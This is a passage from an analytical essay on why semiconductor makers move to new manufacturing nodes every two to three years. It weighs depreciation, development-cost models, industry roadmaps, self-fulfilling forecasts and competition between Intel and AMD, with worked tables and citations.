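Intel had other reasons for the change. Intel (2023) expected it to lower that year's depreciation by $4.2 billion and raise operating profit by about $3 billion. Intel (2024) reported an operating profit of only $93 million for 2023, so the company would probably have shown a large operating loss on the old schedule. Intel was also trying to become a foundry. According to Moyer's *Intel Refocuses Manufacturing*, the company's habit of dropping nodes after a few years had deterred outside customers who needed longer guarantees of supply, and it now planned to keep three of its nodes in production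 for longer.

Some of Intel's equipment did not earn for as long as the company had hoped. In the third quarter of 2024, Intel took charges of $3.1 billion on manufacturing assets, most of them for its Intel 7 node, after comparing its capacity with the demand it expected (TechPowerUp, 2024). Aizcorbe and Kortum's equation explicitly assumes that demand never falls far enough to idle equipment early. Real chipmakers face a serious risk that it will, which gives them a reason to recover their money sooner than the equation requires.

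The episodes suggest that Intel kept its equipment for longer because poor yields had delayed its new nodes. Nothing in its accounts indicates that it delayed a node to give the previous one more time to earn.

### Nodes that run for decades

In the worked example, equipment lasts two to six years, yet foundries still make chips on nodes from the 1990s. *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on electronic waste, reports that most older nodes are still in production, including some from the 1980s. Its main example is the 350-nanometre node of 1995, which is at least twelve generations old and needs about 100 times as much silicon and power as a modern node to do the same work.

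Such nodes make the chips in toys, toothbrushes, chargers and disposable vapes. One microcontroller that Friday and colleagues found in a vape belongs to a range that starts at around 10 cents a chip. Chips costing less than a dollar make up the great majority of the more than 400 billion sold each year, although the advanced nodes bring in most of the revenue. The old factories need little or no new investment, so a foundry can sell at these prices and still make money on every wafer.

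This follows from the shutdown condition, under which production continues as long as the price covers the cost of making another chip. The equation for $\tau$ fails because it assumes that better chips constantly push down the price of old ones. An electric toothbrush needs a chip that can read a button and run a motor, and its maker would gain nothing from a thousand times as many transistors. If the price of the old chip stops falling before it reaches $c$, no finite $\tau$ satisfies the shutdown condition, and the equipment runs until it wears out or customers stop buying. Intel's nodes had shorter lives largely because it sold processors, whose buyers care about having the latest.

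Foundries' combined revenue from old nodes is hard to determine because the industry no longer publishes production by node. Friday and colleagues rely on consultants' estimates, which show older nodes providing steady income. There is a firm figure for TSMC, the largest foundry, which gets 34 percent of its revenue from the N7 family and older nodes. The share for the whole sector is higher, because foundries that never built a more advanced node earn all their revenue from N7-class or older technology.

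Friday and colleagues argue that these long-running sales help pay the several billion dollars it takes to develop each node. They do, but later sales add less than the number of years suggests. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a dollar earned twenty years from now is worth about 25 cents today. A company deciding whether to develop a node would be unwise to count heavily on sales that far off. Its decision rests mostly on what the node can earn in its first several years, while it is the most advanced available and just after a newer one arrives.

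### No time at the front

Slower progress should lengthen production lives further. If quality improved only as fast as density, doubling about every ten years instead of every two, $g$ would fall from 0.35 to 0.07, and the production life in the worked example would rise from 2.9 years to about 7.5. That overstates the change, because new nodes still save a lot of power, but more expensive equipment also tends to lengthen production lives.

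A longer production life does not require a longer cadence. The number of nodes in production at once is roughly the production life divided by the cadence, so a company whose nodes last 7.5 years could introduce a new one every 2.5 years and run three at a time. In the extreme case, which Aizcorbe and Kortum model, equipment improves continuously, so a better machine is available immediately after a company buys one. Each generation is superseded at once but still repays its cost.

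Two simplifications make this possible. First, the model takes the pace of progress, $g$, as given and leaves the causes of Moore's law to later research, although in reality that progress comes from spending by chipmakers and their suppliers. Second, the model has no development cost. Its only sunk cost is for equipment, which grows in proportion to output, so a company could introduce a new technology every month in tiny amounts without penalty. A real chipmaker must pay the full development cost of each node, however few wafers it makes, which gives it a reason to wait between nodes.

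## When it pays to move to the next generation: development cost against time in production

Chipmakers must pay to develop each new node, so moving more often raises their development costs. If they wait longer, they keep selling chips from an older process when a newer one would earn more. The most profitable interval between moves balances these costs against the lost earnings, and a simple model shows what it depends on.

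### An illustrative model

As an illustration, suppose a company brings out a new node every $T$ years and each move costs $F$. Between moves, it earns a steady gross profit of $\pi$ a year, which is revenue minus the cost of making the chips, including wear on the machines. The profit it could earn with a new node grows at a rate $h$, and the company discounts future money at a rate $r$. Suppose also that development cost grows at the same rate as profit, an assumption that matters a great deal to the result.

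In present value, one interval earns $\pi(1-e^{-rT})/r - F$. The next interval is $e^{hT}$ times as profitable but starts $T$ years later, so today it is worth $e^{-(r-h)T}$ times as much as the one before. Adding up all future intervals gives

$$V(T) = \frac{\pi\,(1-e^{-rT})/r \;-\; F}{1-e^{-(r-h)T}},$$

which is finite only if $r$ is greater than $h$.

A rougher calculation shows where the best interval comes from. The company spends $F/T$ a year on development. Just after a move it misses nothing, but $T$ years later a new node would earn about $\pi h T$ a year more than the current one, so on average it misses $\pi h T/2$ a year. Lengthening the interval reduces the development bill and increases the missed profit. Their total is lowest when they are equal, at

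$$T \approx \sqrt{\frac{2F}{\pi h}}.$$

The rule for how long equipment lasts has the same form, but the cost of equipment grows with the number of machines, while the company pays the development cost once per node.

The table uses $h = 0.25$, $r = 0.30$ and $\pi = 1$, which makes one year's gross profit the unit of money. It compares a development cost of half a year's profit with one of a full year's profit.

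| Years between nodes | Value if F = 0.5 | Loss against the best interval | Value if F = 1 | Loss against the best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.46 | 30% | −2.79 | more than 100% |
| 2 | 10.55 | 1.5% | 5.30 | 28% |
| 2.5 | 10.71 | – | 6.46 | 12% |
| 3 | 10.61 | 0.9% | 7.02 | 4% |
| 4 | 10.09 | 6% | 7.33 | – |
| 5 | 9.45 | 12% | 7.19 | 2% |

The best interval is about 2.5 years at the lower cost and 4.0 years at the higher one. The square-root rule gives 2.0 and 2.8 years, both too short, because it ignores discounting and compound growth within each interval. The rule is better for predicting whether the interval gets longer or shorter than for calculating its length. A discount rate of 30 percent is high for a large company, but the exact rate has little effect: at 40 percent, the best interval at the lower cost is still only 2.6 years.

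The best interval depends on development cost only through the ratio $F/\pi$, so it stays constant only if cost and profit grow at the same rate. If cost grew 10 percent a year faster than profit, the ratio would double in about seven years, and the best interval would lengthen from 2.5 years to 4. A company that still kept to two years would by then be giving up 28 percent of the value it could have had.

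The table also shows that small departures from the best interval make little difference. At the lower cost, a company that chose either two or three years would lose less than 2 percent, too little to detect in real accounts. Any development cost between about 0.35 and 0.66 of a year's profit puts the best interval between two and three years. The model therefore gives a strong reason against bringing out a node every year and a weaker one against waiting five years, but it doesn't establish two years as the best interval.

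These costs seem realistic, judging by TSMC's accounts. At its 2025 rate, TSMC would spend about NT$740 billion on research over three years. Its gross profit in 2025 was roughly NT$2.3 trillion, so $F$ is about a third of a year's profit, or less, since the research budget also covers other work. At that ratio, the best interval is three years if $h$ is about 0.11 and two years if it is about 0.23. We can't tell which value is closer from TSMC's actual profit growth, because $h$ should include only growth from moving to a new node, and strong demand raises profits on existing nodes too.

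### Small changes in cost, large changes in pace

*The Optimal Pace of Product Updates* (Druehl, Schmidt and Souza, 2004) builds a fuller model of the same choice and opens with Intel's processors as an example. In the model, customers take up a new generation gradually, each generation reduces sales of the one before, and the profit on each unit falls month by month after launch. Development cost is U-shaped in time, because rushing a project adds cost and so does letting it drag on while people lose know-how and move to other work.

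The model was solved numerically for 2,187 combinations of seven parameters. In 74 of them, it never paid to bring out a second generation within the 200 months considered. In the others, the best interval between generations ranged from 8 months to 5.6 years, with a median of 20 months. Faster market growth, quicker uptake and faster-falling margins all shortened the best interval.

Druehl and colleagues were surprised by how strongly the shape of the development-cost curve affected the best pace. A change in shape that altered the cost by only about 10 percent could change the best pace by more than 50 percent. Of the seven parameters, the shape had the second-largest effect on the best pace and the smallest effect on profit. This can happen when the optimum is flat, meaning that many intervals are almost equally profitable, so a small change in cost moves the best one a long way but hardly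 changes what the company earns. The large effect on pace is less surprising given that, over the range they tested, the shape parameter also moves the cheapest development time from 12 months to 48.

The model fits chipmaking imperfectly. It covers product generations rather than nodes. It also assumes that development takes as long as the interval between launches, but chipmakers develop several nodes at once.

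### Intel and its suppliers

Neither model includes where better technology comes from. Chipmakers buy much of it from equipment suppliers such as ASML and Applied Materials, and Flamm describes lithography as the technology that has set the pace for new nodes. Pillai's model of Intel starts with these suppliers.

In that model, suppliers' innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and each one shrinks the smallest possible transistor by the same percentage. Intel can move to the best available equipment at any time, but each move costs it a fixed engineering effort, separate from the price of the machines. To see what it gains, let $\ell$ be the length of a transistor and $N$ the number on a chip. Performance is

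$$m = m_0\,\frac{N^{\alpha}}{\ell},$$

where $m_0$ is a constant and $\alpha$ measures how well Intel's designers turn extra transistors into speed. Intel could add transistors without shrinking them, but the chip would get bigger and dust would ruin more of the dies. Pillai shows that Intel does best to keep the chip's area constant and use each shrink to fit more transistors into it. Performance then rises in proportion to $1/\ell^{\,1+2\alpha}$, and gross profit rises as a power of $1/\ell$ too.

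Intel therefore compares the value of moving now, minus the fixed cost, with the value of waiting for one more innovation. It moves once it has fallen a certain distance behind the best equipment. Because all innovations are the same size, it adopts every $n$th one and moves every $n/\lambda$ years on average.

As in the interval model, the steps stay equal only if the fixed cost grows at the same rate as gross profit. If the cost grew faster, Intel would wait for more innovations each time, and its steps would become larger and less frequent. TSMC's recent nodes have come at longer intervals but with smaller density steps, down to a factor of about 1.2. In Pillai's model, rising development cost alone can't produce that combination, but slower and smaller innovations from suppliers can.

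Pillai uses the model to explain why the performance of Intel's processors grew faster in the 1990s (50 percent a year) than before (28 percent) or afterwards (23 percent). From Intel's thirteen intervals, he estimates that the company adopted every fourth innovation in all three periods. That implies suppliers produced about 0.9 innovations a year in the first period, 2.0 in the second and 1.9 in the third. He attributes the acceleration mainly to the suppliers (a factor of 2.13) and only slightly to better design (1.24).

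Pillai attributes the slowdown entirely to Intel, whose $\alpha$ fell from 0.78 to 0.14 when overheating forced it to adopt multicore chips. By these estimates, a node that shrank transistors by 30 percent multiplied performance by 2.5 in the 1990s and by only 1.6 afterwards. This part of the account is convincing, because the average gap between nodes barely changed, from 2.03 years to 2.10, so the equipment cannot have been the problem. Attributing the slowdown to Intel also settles a doubt that Pillai notes in an earlier version of the paper. Other economists had been cautious about crediting the suppliers with the acceleration because the suppliers' pace hadn't dropped when performance growth did.

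Pillai's explanation of the acceleration is weaker. He had no separate record of when suppliers innovated, so he inferred their pace from Intel's dates. His two factors multiply to 2.64, but performance growth rose only by a factor of 1.79. He also assumed that Intel's steps stayed the same size, but density rose 3.2-fold per node before 1989 and only twofold afterwards.

Allowing for the larger early steps removes most of the discrepancy. Density doubled every 2.7 years before 1989 and every 2.0 years afterwards, so the underlying technology sped up by about a third. Multiplying that speedup by the 1.24 from better design gives about 1.7, close to the observed figure. On this reading, more than half of Intel's change from 4.5-year to two-year intervals came from taking smaller steps. A model of the best interval should explain this kind of choice, which Pillai's estimates hold fixed. Some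 of the change may also be an artefact of dating nodes by processors.

Intel's profits are harder for the economic explanation to account for. Pillai's estimates imply that a 30 percent shrink went with a 42 percent rise in yearly gross profit in the 1990s, but only about a 10 percent rise after 2000. If development cost stayed the same relative to profit, the square-root rule would make the best interval almost 90 percent longer, yet Intel kept to two years. The later estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about two-thirds the size of the estimate. It also compares Intel's profit before and after moving, so it understates the benefit of moving if profit would have fallen without the move.

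### Paying for speed

The interval model treats $F$ as fixed, but a company can usually finish a project sooner by spending more. The economist F. M. Scherer first studied this trade-off with Merton Peck in weapons programmes. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reviews the reasons they gave in 1962 why faster development costs more. Adding people to a project brings diminishing returns. Starting one step before the previous one has finished means working without all of its results. A team that tries several approaches at once pays for some that it turns out not to need.

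Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) works out the mathematics of trying several approaches to a problem. Suppose engineers have ten possible solutions and need only one to work. Each costs one unit of money and takes one month to test, and each has a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 percent however the engineers schedule the tests, but Scherer's formulas show that the schedule changes the time and cost.

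| Schedule | Longest possible time | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 1 month | 1.0 months | 10.0 |
| Two rounds of five | 2 months | 1.3 months | 6.6 |
| Five rounds of two | 5 months | 2.5 months | 5.0 |
| One at a time | 10 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 |

Each further gain in speed costs more than the last. Cutting a project's longest possible duration from ten months to five adds 11 percent to the expected cost, but cutting it from two months to one adds 51 percent. The best completion date is the one at which finishing a month earlier would cost as much as the extra month of benefits is worth, so larger benefits justify finishing sooner.

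TSMC, for example, paid extra to develop its 10-nanometre node faster. Liu (2014), in *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal*, reported that the company had more than 400 research specialists working on the node in three shifts around the clock, with 30 percent more base salary and 50 percent more bonus than their colleagues. TSMC aimed to get ahead of Intel within two years. It did start 10-nanometre production well before Intel reached volume on its own node, in large part because of Intel's poor yields.

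Later TSMC formed a task force to speed up N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Forms Task Force to Accelerate 2nm Chip Production* reported that mass production was then expected to start in late 2025 or early 2026. Production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the task force may have kept N2 on schedule, but it did not visibly bring production forward.

Not everyone accepted that faster development costs more. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Speeding up a slow project can save money, because staff and facilities cost money for as long as it lasts. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave an example in which building two prototype aircraft at once took 51 months and cost $88 million, while building only one took 58 months and cost $90 million. Scherer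 replied that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one after another until one proved good. With up to three prototypes, that takes 66 months on average but costs only $80 million, so the faster option is again the more expensive one.

Evidence from real projects is scarce because companies rarely do the same project twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) used managers' estimates for 29 product innovations to work out how long each project should have taken to maximise expected profit, and compared that with how long it actually took. The comparison depends on managers knowing what a faster or slower project would have cost, which is hard to judge even afterwards.

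Instead of hurrying each node, a chipmaker can run more projects at once, but its engineers then begin each node before they have learned much from the previous one. Scherer found the same problem with testing approaches side by side, since none can benefit from the others' results. Whether the chipmaker hurries its projects or overlaps them, $F$ rises as $T$ gets shorter, which makes a one-year cadence even less attractive than it appears in the table.

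Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996) found in *New Product Development* that a company that improves its development process may benefit more from keeping its launch date and making a better product than from launching sooner. For a chipmaker, that means a larger increase in transistor density at the same interval. Intel attempted a larger increase with its 10-nanometre node, which was long delayed.

### The case that the cadence is an economic optimum

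Put together, the economic argument has five premises:

1. Chipmakers choose when to move to a new node.
2. Each move carries a large development cost, however many wafers the company then makes.
3. The longer a company waits, the more profit it misses by not having a newer node.
4. Development cost and profit have grown at similar rates.
5. Companies have found the interval that balances the cost of moving against the cost of waiting, and it is two to three years.

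Chipmakers can't move to the next generation until suitable equipment exists and the process works, but they can choose to move later than that. In a filing of March 2016, Intel told investors that it expected to "lengthen the amount of time" it used its 14- and 10-nanometre nodes, which eWeek took to mean a cadence of up to two and a half years instead of two. AnandTech's *Intel’s ‘Tick-Tock’ Seemingly Dead, Becomes ‘Process-Architecture-Optimization’* attributed the change to the growing difficulty of making each new node work. However, Pillai lists several earlier generations of equipment that suppliers sold and Intel skipped, which suggests that Intel had some choice about when to move, at least up to 2008.

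A company keeps earning money from a node long after its successor arrives, as Friday and colleagues stress, so it need not recover the development cost while the node is its most advanced. This is the usual reason for doubting the role of development cost, and it rules out the simple account in which each node must pay for itself before the next can begin. But in the interval model, the company gains by putting off the next development bill whether or not it has recovered the last one. If anything, continuing sales of old chips favour a shorter interval, because moving then sacrifices less of the existing profit.

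How much a company loses by waiting depends on what its customers and rivals do. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy think tank, argues that customers expect gains on schedule and that this expectation forces the industry to keep its cadence. If so, a late company loses far more than the value of the improvement in its chips, and it would keep to the schedule even when its own costs favoured waiting. But customers may care more about regular product launches than about regular moves to a new node. In the same 2016 filing, Intel planned to keep launching products every year while using each node for longer.

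The premise that cost and profit grow at the same rate has the least support. Pillai assumes it because Intel's steps showed no trend, so the steadiness of those steps can't also count as evidence for it. The models don't require equal growth rates, and the premise implies that Intel's development cost rose by only about 10 percent per node after 2000.

It is hard to tell whether companies have found the best interval. Since two years and three are almost equally profitable, a company could settle on either by habit and never learn that it had chosen wrongly. An observer couldn't easily tell either, because almost any interval in that range is close to the best one for some plausible set of costs. The economic argument is therefore a good explanation of why chipmakers avoid yearly nodes, but a poor one of why so many of them kept to two years at the same time. A shared timetable could have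 led companies with quite different costs to adopt the same interval, since each would have lost little profit by doing so.

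## Shared roadmaps as an explanation: did the forecast make itself true?

From 1992 until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers drew up joint timetables for future nodes. Common dates help them coordinate, which helps explain why companies with different costs settled on the same interval. However, companies ignored the timetable when it set a slower pace, and TSMC has kept releasing nodes since the last timetable appeared.

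### Why suppliers need a common date

A new node needs lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks (the patterned plates through which the machines project light), design software and customers' finished designs. Volume production cannot start until all of them are ready. If $t_i$ is the date on which supplier $i$ is ready, the node starts at

$$t_{\text{node}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n),$$

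so a company that finishes before the others has spent its money early and gains almost nothing.

Suppliers need a common target because they cannot simply watch each other and adjust. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that a change to one manufacturing step usually requires other firms to change the steps before and after it. Chipmakers have also handed much of their long-range research to equipment makers, universities and consortia, which see only part of one another's work.

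They also need it early. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a talk by Paolo Gargini, who directed technology strategy at Intel and chaired the industry's roadmap. Gargini put the lead time for a new technology at about 15 years, ten of them in university and other laboratories. He argued that extra money pays for more people and equipment but saves very little time, and that the whole industry has to agree on one solution in the end.

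A made-up example shows why several dates could each be stable. Suppose a coating supplier will earn an extra $10 million for every month the new node is in production. The cost of finishing one month sooner rises as the schedule tightens, from $4 million at a three-year pace to $8 million at a two-year pace and $12 million at an 18-month pace.

If everyone else aims for three years, finishing a month late saves the supplier $4 million but loses it $10 million, while finishing a month early costs $4 million and earns nothing. The supplier therefore aims for three years too, and by the same reasoning it aims for two if everyone else does. If everyone else aims for 18 months, however, it makes more money by finishing late. The supplier's own costs rule out a very fast pace, but they don't determine whether it aims for two years or three.

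At the three-year pace, every supplier in this position would gain if all of them finished a month sooner, since each would pay $4 million and earn $10 million. But none can get that gain alone. If everyone believed a published date, it could move the whole group to a faster pace, even if nobody's costs or technology changed.

### From Moore's slogan to an industry timetable

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore used the law at Fairchild and Intel to push engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if its suppliers developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it heavily across the industry. Lécuyer also credits them with setting up the national and international roadmaps, and argues that their skilful management of these helped Intel dominate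 the industry until the mid-2010s.

The formal timetables grew out of American fear of Japanese competition. In 1987 US chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. According to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), about 20 planners from SEMATECH's future members organised workshops on lithography, etching, packaging and other steps. William Spencer later ran SEMATECH, so this is an insider's account.

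In April 1991 a government advisory committee held a workshop called MicroTech 2000, which looked for a way to get about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. Participants drew up a schedule with two-year steps from 1996. Spencer and Seidel write that most people in the industry thought the technology could advance faster but questioned whether it was worthwhile economically.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over the work, with Moore in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met in Texas to agree on a 15-year roadmap with nodes three years apart. Eleven working groups set out what each area of technology would need, and the planners divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allotting 35 percent to lithography. The work cost about $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the companies spent on research.

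For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years. Many experts doubted this, but the familiar pace stayed because they could not agree on a slower one, which is how a common date would work in practice.

Companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* describes how the roadmap's tables marked each future requirement in white if manufacturers had a solution, yellow if they knew of one and red if nobody did. Engineers called the red areas the "red brick wall". The planners told suppliers what the industry would need and when, but did not tell anyone which solution to choose or how to fund the research.

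### From three years to two

Flamm gives the roadmaps part of the credit for the faster cadence of the 1990s. In 1992, SEMATECH adopted a new strategy under Spencer. Its explicit aim, according to Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), was to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. The roadmap process was meant to make this possible by showing which technologies were likely to hold up the rest, so that companies could work on those first.

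The industry reached the two-year pace. The dates below combine the plans that Spencer and Seidel report with Flamm's account of what happened.

| Node | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | Official roadmap (1994) | Actual introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm (120 nm in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The official 1994 roadmap was wrong by one year, then two, then three, while the more ambitious 1991 plan was wrong by only one year each time. So SEMATECH achieved its aim even though the industry's published forecast was wrong. The planners adopted two-year steps in the 1997 edition, after the 250-nanometre node had arrived early.

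Their next attempt to change the pace failed. In the 1999 roadmap they planned a return to three-year intervals, but companies ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre node two years after the previous one. Later editions also scheduled a slower cycle to begin a few years later. Flamm reports repeated calls to slow down because of the high cost of each node, but no company wanted to do so while its rivals might keep the faster pace. Companies are therefore unlikely to follow a published date if they doubt that others will.

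In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), Flamm notes that American chipmakers had a reason to speed up even without coordination, because Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers were putting pressure on them at the time. He also thinks it may be impossible to separate the benefits of joint planning from the effect of the announcement, which gave suppliers a reason to expect and prepare for a faster cycle. Flamm helped shape policy on SEMATECH as a Defense Department official, so he had some stake in its success.

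Two further facts suggest that SEMATECH played a modest role. Intel's processors had already averaged two years between nodes since 1989, before SEMATECH adopted its aim, though some of that may have been Intel catching up with memory makers. Gargini, who helped to start SEMATECH, thought poorly of its research, so its timetable may have mattered more. By McLellan's account, SEMATECH's members worried about helping their competitors, and Intel got better results from imec, a Belgian research centre with a much smaller budget at the time.

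### The argument that the forecast fulfilled itself

Mollick (2006) notes that academics and journalists alike regard Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The argument goes like this:

1. Companies expected their rivals and suppliers to keep to a known schedule.
2. Because they expected this, they planned to keep to it too.
3. Their plans succeeded, so nodes arrived roughly on time and the expectation survived.
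4. Without the forecast, nodes would have arrived at a different pace.

There is good evidence that companies held these expectations and planned around them. Flamm describes how memory makers came to accept three years between products as normal, long before anyone drew up a roadmap. They did so because they believed their competitors would, not because three years would have been the most profitable interval if everyone had been free to choose. Mody finds the same belief among chief executives and even the managers of the roadmap.

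It is much harder to show that the forecast changed the pace. After Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years, memory chips doubled every 18 months, and people changed the law to fit. If the forecast had been self-fulfilling, the pace should have moved towards two years. The argument is stronger if companies were following what they expected of each other, which they could learn from recent launches, rather than anything Moore wrote.

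Tuomi rejects the argument altogether, denying that the law drove the industry or that companies had to follow it to survive. He attributes the rapid progress to unusual economic conditions. Newcomers crowded into the market, and companies invested more in research than demand justified. New uses repeatedly arrived in time to absorb the extra chips: calculators and digital clocks, then larger computers, then the IBM PC in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

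This is a plausible account of why progress was fast, but it doesn't explain regular intervals, since none of these markets appeared on a schedule. Tuomi also acknowledges that expectations played a part. He says Robert Noyce, who later founded Intel with Moore, sold chips at Fairchild for much less than they cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. Companies that base prices on a forecast have a strong incentive to make it come true, and by Tuomi's account such pricing became an accepted way of doing business, with the industry "continuously falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold.

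Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, raises a different objection. He argues that the trend is built into the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. The historian David Brock takes the opposite view. He compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, because the leading institutions agreed to maintain it to help them coordinate. Mody, who describes both positions, is closer to Brock but compares the law to supply and demand, which people create together but experience as a force acting on them.

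The change from three years to two counts against Kelly, because the interval shortened in 1995 without any change in silicon. But Brock's comparison makes the schedule sound easier to enforce than it was. The planners could not get anyone to follow the slower timetable of 1999, and no agreement could make a process work before engineers knew how to do it.

### Intel's failure and the end of the roadmap

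Intel believed in the schedule as firmly as any company and had done more than most to promote it. Such belief can lead a company to spend money and start early, but it cannot raise yields, and Intel still brought its 10-nanometre node into volume production three years late.

The targets for memory chips show both the value of early warning and its limits. In 2001 the planners expected the area of a memory cell, which stores one bit, to shrink 33-fold by 2013, although nobody then knew how to make cells that small. They changed the 2013 target four times, according to Kyu's figures, but the final one, set in 2013 itself, was close to the original, implying a 29-fold reduction. Kyu argues that researchers found the necessary new transistor structure barely in time because the roadmap had shown the problem 12 years ahead. The next forecast, made in 2011 for 2017, failed, as the cell size listed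 in the 2017 edition was twice as large as the target.

By then the international roadmap had ended. Its last edition came out in 2016, when only a few companies were still developing new manufacturing processes, according to Semiconductor Digest. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, covers whole computing systems as well as chips, and Gargini became its first chairman. The end of the old roadmap cannot have caused Intel's slowdown, because Intel had already announced a longer cadence in 2015.

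According to HPCwire, the final roadmap predicted that the traditional shrinking of transistors would stop making economic sense in 2021. TSMC did not follow that forecast. Since 2021 it has brought out N3 and N2, each with smaller circuits than the last, so it did not need an industry-wide roadmap to keep its pace.

This is strong evidence that the public roadmap had become unnecessary, but weaker evidence that coordination didn't matter. In 2017, by McLellan's count, only four companies were building factories for the most advanced processors and other logic chips. A supplier with four customers can ask each one for its plans, and TSMC announces its own dates years ahead. The time between TSMC's nodes has also grown from two years to nearly three since 2020. Losing the shared timetable could have contributed, although harder engineering is enough to explain it.

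### Product launches as a timetable

Large customers may now fill part of the roadmap's role in keeping chipmakers on schedule. Apple releases new iPhones every autumn and has usually been the first big buyer of TSMC's new nodes. It put N7 chips in its 2018 phones and N5 chips in its 2020 phones. N3 went into production a few months too late for the 2022 launch, so Apple's first N3 phones came out in 2023. A short delay can cost a foundry most of a year's sales to its largest customer, which gives the foundry and its suppliers a strong reason to finish on time.

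Yearly phone launches tend to make the interval between nodes a whole number of years, but they don't determine how many. Apple's 2021 and 2022 phones used refined versions of N5, so customers who expect something new every autumn can get it whether nodes are two or three years apart. Phone launches also give laboratories little help in choosing what to work on for the 2030s, and guiding that kind of long-range research was what the roadmap did best.

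## Competition and races: do rivals speed the cadence or slow it?

A chipmaker loses more from a late node when its customers can buy from a rival, so competition gives it a reason to hurry. But competition also lowers prices, which reduces the profit that pays for development. In theory, either effect can be larger. In the best study of the question, on Intel and AMD, they almost cancel out.

Under the square-root rule, the best interval is $T \approx \sqrt{2F/(\pi h)}$, where $\pi h$ is the yearly profit a company misses out on for each year its node ages. A rival that halves $\pi$ and leaves $h$ unchanged lengthens the best interval by about 40 percent. If customers also become so quick to leave that $h$ triples, the interval is about 18 percent shorter than it was without the rival. Competition can therefore lower the profit on both new and old nodes and still speed up the cadence, but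 only if it widens the gap between what the two earn.

### A race that leaves both companies worse off

Suppose two chipmakers share $24 billion of gross profit over six years. Each can release a new node every three years (two nodes in total) or every two years (three nodes). If both keep the same pace, they split the profit equally. If one is faster, it gets $18 billion and the other gets $6 billion. If one stops developing nodes, it gets nothing and its rival gets everything. The table shows what each has left after paying for development, in billions of dollars.

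| Pace of company A | Pace of company B | A and B, if a node costs $3 billion | A and B, if a node costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 years | 3 years | 9 and 0 | 3 and −4 |
| 2 years | 2 years | 3 and 3 | −3 and −3 |
| 2 years | drops out | 15 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| 3 years | drops out | 18 and 0 | 14 and 0 |

When a node costs $3 billion, the two companies would earn more if both kept to a three-year cadence. But each earns $3 billion more by choosing two years, whatever its rival does, so both choose two years and make half what they would have earned at three. Real chipmakers behaved similarly when they ignored the slower timetable of 1999.

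At $5 billion a node, the market cannot support two companies at the two-year pace, so one has to leave. If that company cannot come back, the survivor earns most by slowing to three years. But if it can, slowing down is risky, because a returning company that moved every two years would make $3 billion and leave the survivor with a loss. A company with no active competitor might therefore keep up a fast cadence to guard against a rival's return.

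In the example, faster progress doesn't increase total sales. That is a poor assumption for computers, because most buyers already own one and need a reason to replace it.

### Intel with and without AMD

Processors hardly wear out, so a company that sells them competes with the chips it has already sold. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements. Even a monopolist would have lost most of those sales if its new chips had been no better than its old ones.

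*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates how much competition from AMD affected Intel's innovation. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 percent of PC processors. The data cover 1993 to 2004 and include processor speeds, prices, production costs, sales, research spending and surveys of which computers people owned.

Since nobody has observed Intel without AMD, Goettler and Gordon built a model of the industry, fitted it to the data and then removed AMD from it. Each quarter, a company in the model sets a price and spends an amount $x$ on research. If the research succeeds, its chip gets 20 percent better. The chance of success is

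$$\frac{ax}{1+ax},$$

where $a$ measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar adds less to the chance than the one before. A company that has fallen behind can learn from the leader, and by their estimate this makes its research about four times as effective when it is one step back. Buyers compare the new chips with the one they own and with what they expect to appear later. With seven parameters, the model roughly reproduces 15 features of the real industry, such as average prices and how often each company improved its best chip.

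| Simulated industry | Chance per quarter that the best chip improves | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $194 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $297 |
| Two companies identical to Intel | 0.501 | $147 |

Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster as a monopolist, doubling performance every 18.3 months instead of every 19.0. It would have doubled its research spending to do this. Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because prices would have been about 50 percent higher.

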